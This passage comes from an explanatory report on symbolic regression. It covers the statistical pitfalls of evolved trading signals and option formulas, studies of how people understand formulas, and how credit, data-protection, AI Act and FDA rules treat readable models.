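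Traders often judge a signal by its Sharpe ratio, its average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that return. The American stock market's long-run ratio is roughly 0.4. A worthless signal has a true ratio of zero, but measured over T years its ratio will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√T. If a researcher tries many worthless signals and keeps the best, its expected ratio looks like this:

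| Worthless signals tried | Best ratio over 5 years | Best ratio over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 | 1.09 |

The best of 1,000 useless formulas seems to achieve more than three times the stock market's ratio, but its expected ratio in the following years is zero. These figures assume the formulas' signals are independent. Formulas bred from one another are often similar, so a search through a million of them amounts to fewer independent tries, though still many.

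A researcher who picks the best of many formulas can allow for luck by requiring a higher Sharpe ratio. If 1,000 independent signals are all worthless, the best of them has a 5% chance of reaching an annualized ratio of about 1.74 over five years. The number of tries must include those that the researcher abandoned. The researcher can also hold back the most recent years and test the chosen formula on them once. If the researcher adjusts the search after seeing the result and tests again, those years have become training data.

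In a study published in 1999, Franklin Allen and Risto Karjalainen evolved trading rules for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, using daily prices from 1928 to 1995. Each rule was a tree, as in symbolic regression, and returned a decision to hold the index or stay out of it. In later periods reserved for testing, the rules did not consistently earn more than holding the index after trading costs. They did tend to be in the market when returns were positive and volatility was low. Allen and Karjalainen traced most of this to a slight tendency for one day's return to resemble the last, which was too weak to cover trading costs.

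Bumin and colleagues cite a study in which genetic programming predicted the S&P 500 better than multiple regression did. Beating another statistical model is easier than making a profit, which also requires the gains from trading on the forecast to exceed the trading costs.

#### Decay

A real market signal can weaken once investors know about it, unlike a physical law such as Coulomb's law. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published variables that had predicted American share returns. The average return from trading on them was 26% lower in the years after the original data ended, and 58% lower after publication. A signal that earned 10% a year in the original study would therefore earn 7.4% until publication and 4.2% afterwards. Selection and chance can explain at most the first drop. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop to investors trading on the published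 research, which moved prices and reduced the remaining profit.

Traders can struggle to detect in time that a signal has stopped working. A signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 still earns less than the safe investment in about one year out of six, and a signal that no longer works does so in one year out of two. One bad year is therefore weak evidence that a signal has failed. A readable formula can help because the trader may know why it used to work and can check whether that reason still applies. For example, if the formula picks shares that fell because investment funds had to sell them by a fixed date, the trader can find out whether funds still face such deadlines.

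### Option prices

Options look like a better subject for symbolic regression because theory already supplies formulas. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on a later date. The Black–Scholes formula gives its value from the share price, the strike, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility. Traders often use the formula in reverse to find the volatility that matches the option's market price. This "implied volatility" has no simple exact formula, so computers find it by repeated approximation.

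Short approximations exist. In 1988 Menachem Brenner and Marti Subrahmanyam showed that, when the strike is close to the share price,

volatility ≈ 2.5 · option price / (share price · √time in years).

If a share trades at $100 with a true volatility of 20% and the interest rate is zero, a one-year call option with a strike of $100 is worth $7.97, and the approximation gives a volatility of about 20%. With a strike of $120, the option is worth $2.15 and the approximation gives about 5%, which is useless. A search for a formula that works over a wider range of strikes would resemble the recovery tests on physics equations, because a computer can generate any number of noiseless examples.

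Market prices are harder because they depart from Black–Scholes. In 1998 N. K. Chidambaran, Jevons Lee and Joaquin Trigueros used genetic programming to look for better pricing formulas, starting the search from Black–Scholes. They simulated share prices that sometimes jump, which Black–Scholes does not allow for, and the evolved formulas came closer to the true option prices than Black–Scholes did. In a simulation the true price is known and the rules that generate prices stay the same. A stricter test would be to fit a formula to one year's market quotes and use it to price the next year's options, when volatility might have doubled.

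A bank can also check an option formula against rules that hold in any market. For instance, a call must never become more valuable as the strike rises, or a trader could make a riskless profit by buying the option with the lower strike and selling the one with the higher strike. An analyst can check a short formula by differentiating it with respect to the strike and seeing whether the slope is ever positive. For a neural network, the analyst would usually have to test many points and could miss a violation between them.

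## How well people understand the formulas

Readable formulas are supposed to help doctors, loan officers and refused applicants as well as bank analysts. An analyst can differentiate an option formula with respect to the strike, but most of the others can't. Researchers rarely measure how much those other readers understand, and instead measure the length of the formula. *GENSR* (2026) measures interpretability by the number of symbols in the final equation, and *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) by the number of nodes.

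A formula can be shorter than a competing method's and still be very long. *GESR* (2026) compares programs by average node count but allows formulas of up to 80 nodes, four times the most that Aldeia thinks a person can comfortably read. In *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024), Operon's formulas for the Feynman equations had a median of 50 nodes. Most readers would probably give up on these and on a competitor's larger formulas, although the paper suggests that experts may find Operon's more readable because they are smaller.

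### Where the node count goes wrong

The sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ is much easier to reason about than sin(exp(x/y)), even though it has 31 nodes (eight variables, eight weights, eight multiplications and seven additions) and the other formula has five. One more unit of x₃ always adds w₃, whatever the values of the other seven variables, and anyone with a calculator can work out the total. But PySR's default cap of 30 nodes would rule out the sum.

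The nested formula has no such rule. With y fixed at 1, it gives 0.41 at x = 1, 0.89 at x = 2, 0.94 at x = 3 and −0.93 at x = 4. Between x = 3 and x = 4 the exponential grows from 20 to 55, which takes the sine through more than five complete waves, but the four values alone look like a gentle rise followed by a fall.

Several common measures get this pair the wrong way round:

| Measure | sin(exp(x/y)) | Sum of eight weighted variables |
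|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 5 | 31 |
| Nodes, with each sine or exponential counted as 5 | 13 | 31 |
| Levels in the expression tree | 4 | 5 to 9, depending on the brackets |
| Functions applied directly to another function | 1 | 0 |

The measure in the second row gives harder operators a larger weight and adds up the weights. Brush, the program with if-then splits from Aldeia and colleagues, controls complexity this way. The weights in the table are only an example, but no sensible choice would make the nested formula count as harder than the sum. The sine and the exponential would each need a weight above 14, and at that weight a plain log x would count as harder than a sum of four weighted variables.

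Adding up weights also ignores where the operators are. If addition and division have the same weight, sin(x) + exp(y) gets the same score as sin(exp(x/y)), though a reader can study the first formula one piece at a time. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) similarly notes that f(x) + h(x)·g(x), which has eight nodes, may be easier to think about than f(g(h(x))), which has four. Tree depth is also a poor measure, because a long chain of additions is deep but easy to understand. It is more useful to count functions nested inside other functions. PySR users can limit this nesting directly, for example by forbidding an exponential inside a sine.

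### A survey of 334 readers

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tested people to find out what makes a formula hard to understand. They generated 1,000 random formulas from arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Each respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions about the formulas, with four options per question.

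Half of the questions asked for a formula's output or its graph, such as the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) at x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, which is about −41. The other half asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it stays within bounds or is undefined somewhere. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The researchers recruited students and staff at their institutes and posted the survey on Twitter and on a Reddit forum for casual mathematics. They received 334 responses, with 2,672 answers in total.

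They then grouped the answers by four features of the formula and kept the 73 groups with at least ten answers. Each group's score is the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence, with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If 80% of the answers were right and the average confidence was 0.67, for example, the score would be about 53%. A linear model fitted to the 73 scores gives

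score = 79.1 − 0.2·N − 0.5·O − 3.4·F − 4.5·C,

where N is the number of nodes, O the number of operations, F the number of operations other than plain arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and C the number of times one of these is applied directly to another. Higher scores mean easier formulas. Adding a weighted variable to a sum costs 1.8 points, because it brings four nodes and two operations. Putting a sine around part of a formula costs 4.1 points, or 8.6 if that part is itself a sine or a square root.

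By this measure, sin(exp(x/y)) scores 65.3 and the sum of eight weighted variables scores 65.4. Rating them about equal is more reasonable than comparing their node counts, 5 and 31, though most people would probably still prefer the sum. Both scores take the model to or beyond the limits of its survey data, which included no exponentials and no formulas longer than the sum.

The model accounts for about half of the variation between groups that were left out of the fitting. It describes the average respondent, and the respondents were mostly people from universities and people who enjoy mathematics. Virgolin and colleagues had too few respondents to fit separate models for beginners and experts, so the weights could be quite different for a ward nurse.

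#### Searching for formulas that score well

The researchers then compared two genetic programming searches, one that optimized for accuracy and their score, and one that optimized for accuracy and node count. They used 13 data sets, with 50 runs on each. On the Boston housing data, using the score gave more readable formulas with no loss of accuracy. The search guided by the score typically found five-node formulas made only of arithmetic, with an error of 0.33 (as a share of the variance). The search guided by node count found four-node formulas with an error of 0.34. Four-node formulas must contain a function such as a sine or a logarithm, because arithmetic alone always gives an odd number of nodes.

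On other data the gain is less clear. For the noise made by aircraft wings, five-node formulas from both searches had an error of 0.59. The score-guided search did better only because it also kept longer formulas, reaching 0.52 with 13 nodes. Virgolin and colleagues compared the two searches at the same position on each one's Pareto front, such as near the accurate end, so the formulas they compared often differed in length. They judged the new formulas more readable by inspection, without running a second survey.

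### One expert and the COVID-19 forecasts

The survey's variables were called x₁ and x₂ and had no meaning, but in practice readers know something about the variables. A doctor would recognize weight/(height·height) as the body-mass index but would be puzzled by sodium/(age·age). The two formulas have the same shape, so no measure based on shape can distinguish them. In a similar example from the rules of the 2022 SRBench competition, an expert might reasonably prefer a long formula that contains the body-mass index to a shorter one that contains atan(log(√age)/height).

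In that competition, the programs had to forecast COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York State two weeks ahead, using data from August 2020 to April 2022. Maimuna Majumder, an infectious-disease specialist and one of the organisers, then rated her agreement with the statement "I trust this model" for each formula on a scale from 1 to 5. She saw each formula next to two plots of its forecasts, its R², a simplicity score and the name of the program that produced it.

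Her ratings therefore weren't independent of accuracy and size, and the program's reputation might have influenced them too. The simplicity score was minus the base-5 logarithm of the node count, rounded to one decimal place. It would give sin(exp(x/y)) a score of −1.0 and the sum of eight weighted variables −2.1, so it has the same flaw as counting nodes. It ignores small differences between long formulas, however, giving the same score to formulas with 85 and 90 nodes.

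The accuracy that Majumder saw may also have been inflated. Under the rules, she was to judge the model with the median accuracy from each program's ten runs. But according to de Franca and colleagues, the organisers used the model with the highest R² on the test data.

The final score was the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust, a kind of average that a single low value pulls down sharply. On the SRBench results page, uDSR, which combines neural networks with genetic programming, came first of eight programs with 5.75. QLattice scored 5.21, PySR 4.17 and the transformer E2E came last with 2.72. These can't be averages of the raw values, since R² is never above 1 and the simplicity score is negative, so they probably combine each program's rank on the three criteria, as the scores in the competition's other track did.

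Such scores don't show how far the expert agreed with the numerical measures. If 8 is the best rank, a program ranked 8 for accuracy, 8 for simplicity and 4 for trust has a harmonic mean of 6, and so does a program ranked 6 on all three. Several programs produced accurate forecasts. The winner found a fairly simple linear model with one interaction, which the organisers call plausible. This fits the idea that experts like short formulas with familiar parts, but it is one case.

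SRBench++, a later paper on the same experiment, published in 2024, explains why such ratings are hard to obtain. An expert first has to decide what counts as interpretable. Comparing every model with every other is also difficult, because pairing the models from eight programs for each of three forecasts gives 84 pairs. Other researchers can't repeat an expert's judgement for a new program the way they can repeat a node count. With only one expert, nobody knows whether a second epidemiologist would have given similar ratings.

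### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

A rating of trust doesn't show whether the reader understands the model. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested understanding more directly in experiments published in 2021, with 3,800 participants in all. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that had either two or eight variables. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction.

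Participants who saw the weights of the two-variable model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than other participants. Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, for example on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers think the extra information overloaded participants, who may have been too busy calculating to notice that an apartment was unusual.

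This result weakens the argument that a readable formula lets a clinician or model checker catch errors. It doesn't refute the argument, because the participants were ordinary people doing a short online task, while a model checker has days and knows what to look for. The eight-variable model was a weighted sum, like the easy example above. A reader can follow each term and still have trouble keeping the whole formula in mind.

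A 2022 study by Andrew Bell and colleagues found something similar. In two public policy settings, they tested how well people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important variable. People could understand black-box models about as well as interpretable ones. The researchers suggest this is partly because more information about a model can confuse its users.

None of these experiments used a formula from symbolic regression, and the studies of patients and borrowers described earlier report no test in which practising clinicians or loan officers used one. The closest is the review of the hypertension formula, but the team that reviewed it, which included a specialist, had also built it. So it is unknown whether a loan officer with an evolved formula would explain a refusal better, or spot a wrong one more often, than a colleague with a scorecard. A lender could find out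 fairly cheaply by giving each officer a mix of ordinary applications and a few on which the model is badly wrong.

### The mathematics a reader needs

Formulas are harder to understand than rules. Aldeia and colleagues say this is one reason people often prefer decision trees when a model has to be interpretable, and they use it as part of their case for adding if-then splits. According to *Evolving Explanations*, even fairly small formulas can be hard for experts in a field who lack a strong mathematical background. For example, a nurse can follow "21 or more breaths a minute" without training but needs some algebra to see that 0.537/E rises steeply as E approaches zero.

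Some experimental evidence supports simpler formats. In 2011 Johan Huysmans and colleagues had people solve problems using classification models in four forms: decision tables, decision trees, if-then rules, and rules whose conditions contain weighted sums. People with the tables answered more accurately, quickly and confidently. The experiment did not include nonlinear formulas, which would presumably have been even harder to use.

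The advantage of rules disappears when the relationship is smooth. The decision tree that imitated mean arterial pressure was far too long to read, whereas most clinicians can manage a weighted sum of two numbers. Clinicians also rarely need to do the algebra. They put a patient's figures into a calculator, which is enough to use the Cockcroft–Gault equation safely in ordinary cases. The mathematical demands matter in unusual cases, when clinicians need to understand the equation.

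### Undue trust, and whether plots help

A short equation looks like physics, so readers may trust it as they would a physical law. Ferguson and colleagues warn that simplified equations can behave in complicated ways, mislead their users and increase trust inappropriately.

They recommend visual aids and simple rules of thumb. SRBench++ similarly recommends that programs supply plots, measures of uncertainty, partial derivatives and alternative formulas of similar accuracy. A partial derivative is the slope of the output as one variable changes. For sin(exp(x/y)) with y = 1, the slope is about 7 at x = 3 and −20 at x = 4, which warns readers that a small increase in x can either raise or lower the output.

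A plot can reveal faults that are hard to see in a written formula, but only if it covers the right range. One of the heart-failure formulas described earlier has a fault just below the lowest ejection fraction in the data, where its prediction jumps from near-certain death to almost no risk as the ejection fraction falls. A plot that stopped at the lowest value in the data would show only the risk rising smoothly as the heart weakens, and might make readers trust the formula more.

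People can also misread plots. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues interviewed and observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about SHAP and a program that charts additive models of the EBM type. The data scientists trusted both tools too much, and few could correctly describe what the charts showed. These were specialists looking at one of the most readable kinds of model, so plots alone are unlikely to protect a busy doctor from a misleading formula.

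Another approach is to explain the formula in words. A language model's explanation may sound right but misstate the formula, so *Evolving Explanations* translates the explanation back into a formula and compares the two. For instance, "the risk rises with x and falls with y" fits both x/y and x − y, so translating it back could give the wrong formula and show that the explanation was too vague. This comparison doesn't measure whether readers understand the explanation.

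*rEGGression* (2025) describes an interactive tool for searching through the many formulas that a program has found, so that readers don't have to accept a single answer. A cardiologist could use such a tool to exclude formulas that ignore blood pressure, or to see how often a surprising term appears among the accurate ones. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that experts review candidate formulas while the search is still running.

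Letting an expert reject formulas during the search should remove absurd ones, and it would make the surviving formula easier for that expert to read. But if a cardiologist discards every formula that contradicts current thinking, the final formula will agree with current thinking regardless of the data, so its plausibility is no longer evidence that it is right. Asking a second expert who took no part in the search, or testing the formula on patients from another hospital, would be a better check.

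## What the rules require and what is used in practice

The main American and European rules that lenders and hospitals must follow call for explanations, tests or documents, but none requires a model that a person can read. A readable formula still helps meet most of them. The table shows the rules as of December 2026. Governments withdrew, rewrote or postponed several of them in the preceding two years.

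| Rule | Duty | What a readable formula adds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Give refused applicants specific reasons | Shows which variables count, but not how to rank them |
| General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (EU) | Explain automated decisions intelligibly | Makes an explanation easy to work out, but doesn't replace it |
| Model risk guidance for banks (US) | Nothing enforceable | Makes testing easier |
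| AI Act, credit scoring (EU) | Documentation, human oversight and output that users can interpret, from December 2027 | Makes the output easier to interpret |
| AI Act, medical devices (EU) | The same, from August 2028 | The same |
| Exemption for clinical decision support (US) | Let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, or follow the rules for medical devices | May keep software outside the device rules |

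### Reasons for a refused loan

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, an American lender that refuses an applicant must give reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues. The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons, according to the CFPB notice that Justia (2024) republishes.

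Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons that accurately describe factors it actually scored. It must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant would find it puzzling, such as the age of their car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, though it states that more than four are unlikely to help.

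A lender with a black-box model can meet this standard by picking the factors with a method such as SHAP. Those factors may be inaccurate, since explanation methods can disagree even about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against an applicant. If the lender uses a short formula instead, it at least knows every variable that can affect the score.

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, it told them not to choose the closest reason on a sample form if that wasn't the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, but the agency no longer has a published warning aimed at complex models.

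### One formula, several answers

A visible formula doesn't settle what the principal reason was. Suppose a lender uses

risk = 2·U·D,

where U is credit utilisation and D is debt payments as a share of income. A typical applicant has U = 0.3 and D = 0.2, which gives a risk of 0.12. A refused applicant has U = 0.9 and D = 0.5, which gives 0.90. The two risks differ by 0.78, and the share that belongs to each variable depends on which one the lender changes first:

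| Method | Credited to utilisation | Credited to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Change utilisation first | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Change debt first | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Average of the two | 0.42 | 0.36 |

SHAP averages over both orders, which makes utilisation the bigger reason by a small margin. Changing utilisation first makes debt the bigger reason by a large margin. Taking logarithms would make the order irrelevant here, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Utilisation then adds ln 3, or 1.10, and debt adds ln 2.5, or 0.92. But this works only for a pure product, and choosing the logarithmic scale is itself a convention.

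The commentary to Regulation B accepts two methods by name. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. Both methods work only if each factor has its own points, as it does on a scorecard. When a formula multiplies two variables, neither has its own points, so the lender needs another method. The commentary allows any method whose results are substantially similar. Averaging is a natural candidate, because on a scorecard it gives exactly the gaps that the commentary describes.

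The main reason for a refusal can also depend on the comparison group. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 0.30, and applicants who only just pass typically have U = 0.7 and D = 0.2, a risk of 0.28. Compared with these applicants, averaging attributes 0.14 of the extra risk to utilisation and 0.48 to debt. Debt is now the main reason, although the formula and the applicant are the same.

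A lender whose model has two variables can name both as reasons, but with seven variables and room for about four reasons, the method determines which variables the applicant isn't told about. A lender should therefore choose the method and the comparison group in advance and write them down, whether its model is a formula or a black box.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice explained this phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the assessment worked and got too little information to check it.

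The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much changes in her personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

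The lender in the example above could answer in the way the Court suggested. At a limit of 0.30, the refused applicant would have passed with a utilisation of 30% and the same debt, or with debt payments at 16% of income and the same utilisation. A person can work out these figures from 2·U·D in a minute. A lender with boosted trees can find similar figures by running the model on altered inputs, so the ruling doesn't require a readable formula. Under the ruling, publishing the formula isn't enough to meet the duty, which fits the evidence that many people struggle to read formulas. The ruling leaves open whether a formula as short as 2·U·D counts as "complex".

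This right mainly concerns decisions made without real human involvement, such as instant credit decisions. Since a December 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, it also applies to scores that lenders rely on heavily. It rarely matters when a doctor weighs a formula's output with other evidence before deciding.

The GDPR has influenced data-protection law in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. According to Kanziga and colleagues, none of these laws sets a specific standard of interpretability for credit decisions. Their hybrid of a scorecard and boosted trees shows how unequal explanations can become without such a standard. On the East African data, people with primary education or less were 32 percentage points more likely than people with secondary education to get a prediction that relied heavily on the opaque boosted trees. The gap between Ugandans and Kenyans was 22 points,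 and there was little difference between men and women.

### Sensitive variables and their stand-ins

Anyone who reads a formula can see whether it contains sex or ethnicity, but not whether another variable stands in for ethnicity, because that depends on the population the formula is applied to. Suppose a lender accepts applicants who have lived at their address for at least three years and rejects everyone else, and that 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 40% from another have done so. The second group's acceptance rate is then 0.67 times the first's, although the rule doesn't mention ethnicity.

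A 2026 study of real applications found a ratio of the same size. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* used 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe, of which 15.2% ended in default. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) compared a readable logistic regression with black boxes, all trained without sensitive variables:

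| Model | AUROC | Disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes, relative to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Neural network's AUROC and ratio after one correction (adversarial debiasing) | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The readable model's results were less unequal across groups than the neural network's, but still far from equal. In adversarial debiasing, a second model is trained to predict each applicant's group from the first model's workings, and training penalises the first model whenever the prediction is correct. Another correction, which reweights the training cases, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUROC by 1.1 points. The lender held no record of ethnicity, so the researchers inferred it from surnames and neighbourhoods, and the ratios could differ for applicants' actual groups.

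Symbolic regression can include such a correction in the search. Ferguson and colleagues suggest adding a fairness measure as a goal alongside accuracy and size, so that the Pareto front also shows the trade-off between equality and the other two goals. Like any test for stand-ins, this requires data on who belongs to which group. American lenders generally can't ask for an applicant's race outside mortgage lending. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened the exceptions that let companies process sensitive data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias.

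In April 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, the US rule on credit discrimination, and the change took effect on 21 July. Under the test, a practice could be unlawful because of its effect, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Regulation B had recognised the test since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account from the National Consumer Law Center. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the new rule in federal court. Two of the four plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, have a commercial stake because they help companies find bias in their models. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the written arguments will run until 12 January 2027 and expects an appeal whoever wins.

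For now, the CFPB's rules still forbid the deliberate use of a protected characteristic, which a visible formula exposes, but they no longer cover unintended effects, which it doesn't. Other laws may still cover those effects. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted claims based on effects under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages.

### Model risk in American banks

Bank supervisors worry about both unfair models and losses from faulty ones. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

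The regulators write that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity, which favours a short formula over a black box. They also expect "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by independent experts with the standing to get a model changed. An expert can challenge a formula directly, as with the Turkish lending formula, whose exponential of assets was bound to explode under inflation. But where it is impractical to evaluate a model's theory, the regulators accept alternatives such as interpretability measures or a comparison with other models.

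The guidance's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, but even a very short formula would probably still fall under the guidance if the bank used statistical methods to find it. The guidance also excludes generative AI, so if a language model proposed the formula, the formula would probably be covered but the language model would not.

*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, rescinds a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. It also announces that regulators plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

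### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their makers must document them, manage their risks, and design them so that lenders can interpret the output and a person can oversee them. The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, but it doesn't require the model itself to be readable.

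These obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the amending regulation, in force since 27 July, moved the start date for credit assessment to 2 December 2027. The European Union's stated reasons include delays to the technical standards companies were meant to follow. For AI in products such as medical devices, the start date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

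The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation in May. In *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, the law firm William Fry reads the draft as covering scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages, including those a lender buys from another company. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), models that a bank uses only to calculate its capital are typically outside the high-risk class. For models outside that class, the Act gives a bank no reason to prefer a formula.

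A formula isn't exempt from the Act just because people can read it. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, but not those that follow rules written solely by people. A formula that a program found in repayment records seems closer to the first kind, though a lender might argue that a fixed equation with three variables is ordinary statistics.

Medical software is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, including software that supports clinical decisions. The high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices under a separate Commission proposal described by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

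### When a clinician can check the basis

The American rule on clinical software comes closest to rewarding a readable model. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support or make recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

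A short formula is a good way to meet the last condition. With the hypertension formula of La Cava and colleagues, a doctor could check each of the six features against the patient's chart and disregard the calcium term if another illness explained the reading. A doctor could not usefully review a formula containing log|log|x₁||, even if it were printed in full. The formula is also only part of the basis for a recommendation. In guidance from 2022, the FDA recommended adding a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation.

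A readable formula could also fail the conditions for other reasons. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave the probability of a specific disease generally counted as a device, and so did software for urgent decisions, which leave no time for review. In January 2026 the FDA issued a more lenient version, under which it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation. The four statutory conditions did not change. Software that fails them can still reach patients, but its maker has to follow the rules for devices, as the makers of many black-box imaging systems already do.

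### Who uses evolved formulas

There is little independent evidence that banks or hospitals make decisions with formulas produced by commercial symbolic regression tools. One such tool, Eureqa, was downloaded more than 80,000 times as free software. In 2017 DataRobot, which sells a platform for building predictive models, bought the company behind Eureqa and added the tool to its paid products. This shows interest in the tool, but not how many customers chose a formula over the other models on offer, or whether any lender refused a loan because of one.

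The QLattice has a longer published record in medicine, with studies of heart failure, pre-eclampsia, Alzheimer's disease and two cancers. Its maker, Abzu, employed authors of several of these studies, so those aren't independent tests. None of the studies reports use in a clinic. Abzu aims the program mainly at scientists, and its standard licence doesn't allow commercial use, so a bank would need a separate agreement.

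The evidence suggests that hospitals use symbolic regression very little. Ferguson and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that awareness of it as a technique for healthcare data remains low. They note that about a third of the data sets in SRBench relate to medicine, but researchers use those data to test algorithms. Established equations such as Cockcroft–Gault are in daily use, but researchers chose the form of these equations themselves, so the equations' success is weak evidence about formulas found by a program.

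Lenders still mostly use logistic scorecards. Ferguson and colleagues cite a credit-scoring formula as an example of symbolic regression in economics, but that formula comes from a research exercise in which Sotiropoulos and colleagues imitated the FICO score. No lender is known to have adopted the formula.

The best evidence that short formulas are used in practice comes from investment funds. In 2016, with permission from the investment firm WorldQuant, Zura Kakushadze published 101 formulas that he described as real-life trading signals. Most fit on a line or two. Outsiders can read them but can't check what the firm earned with them, and a short formula may come from a person's idea as easily as from an automated search.

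Secrecy explains part of the gap. A fund that publishes a profitable formula risks having others trade on it until the profit disappears, and a lender that publishes its score helps applicants game it. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models but don't publish it. The AI Act provides for a public database where makers of high-risk systems describe how their systems work, which may eventually show how many European lenders score people with a formula.
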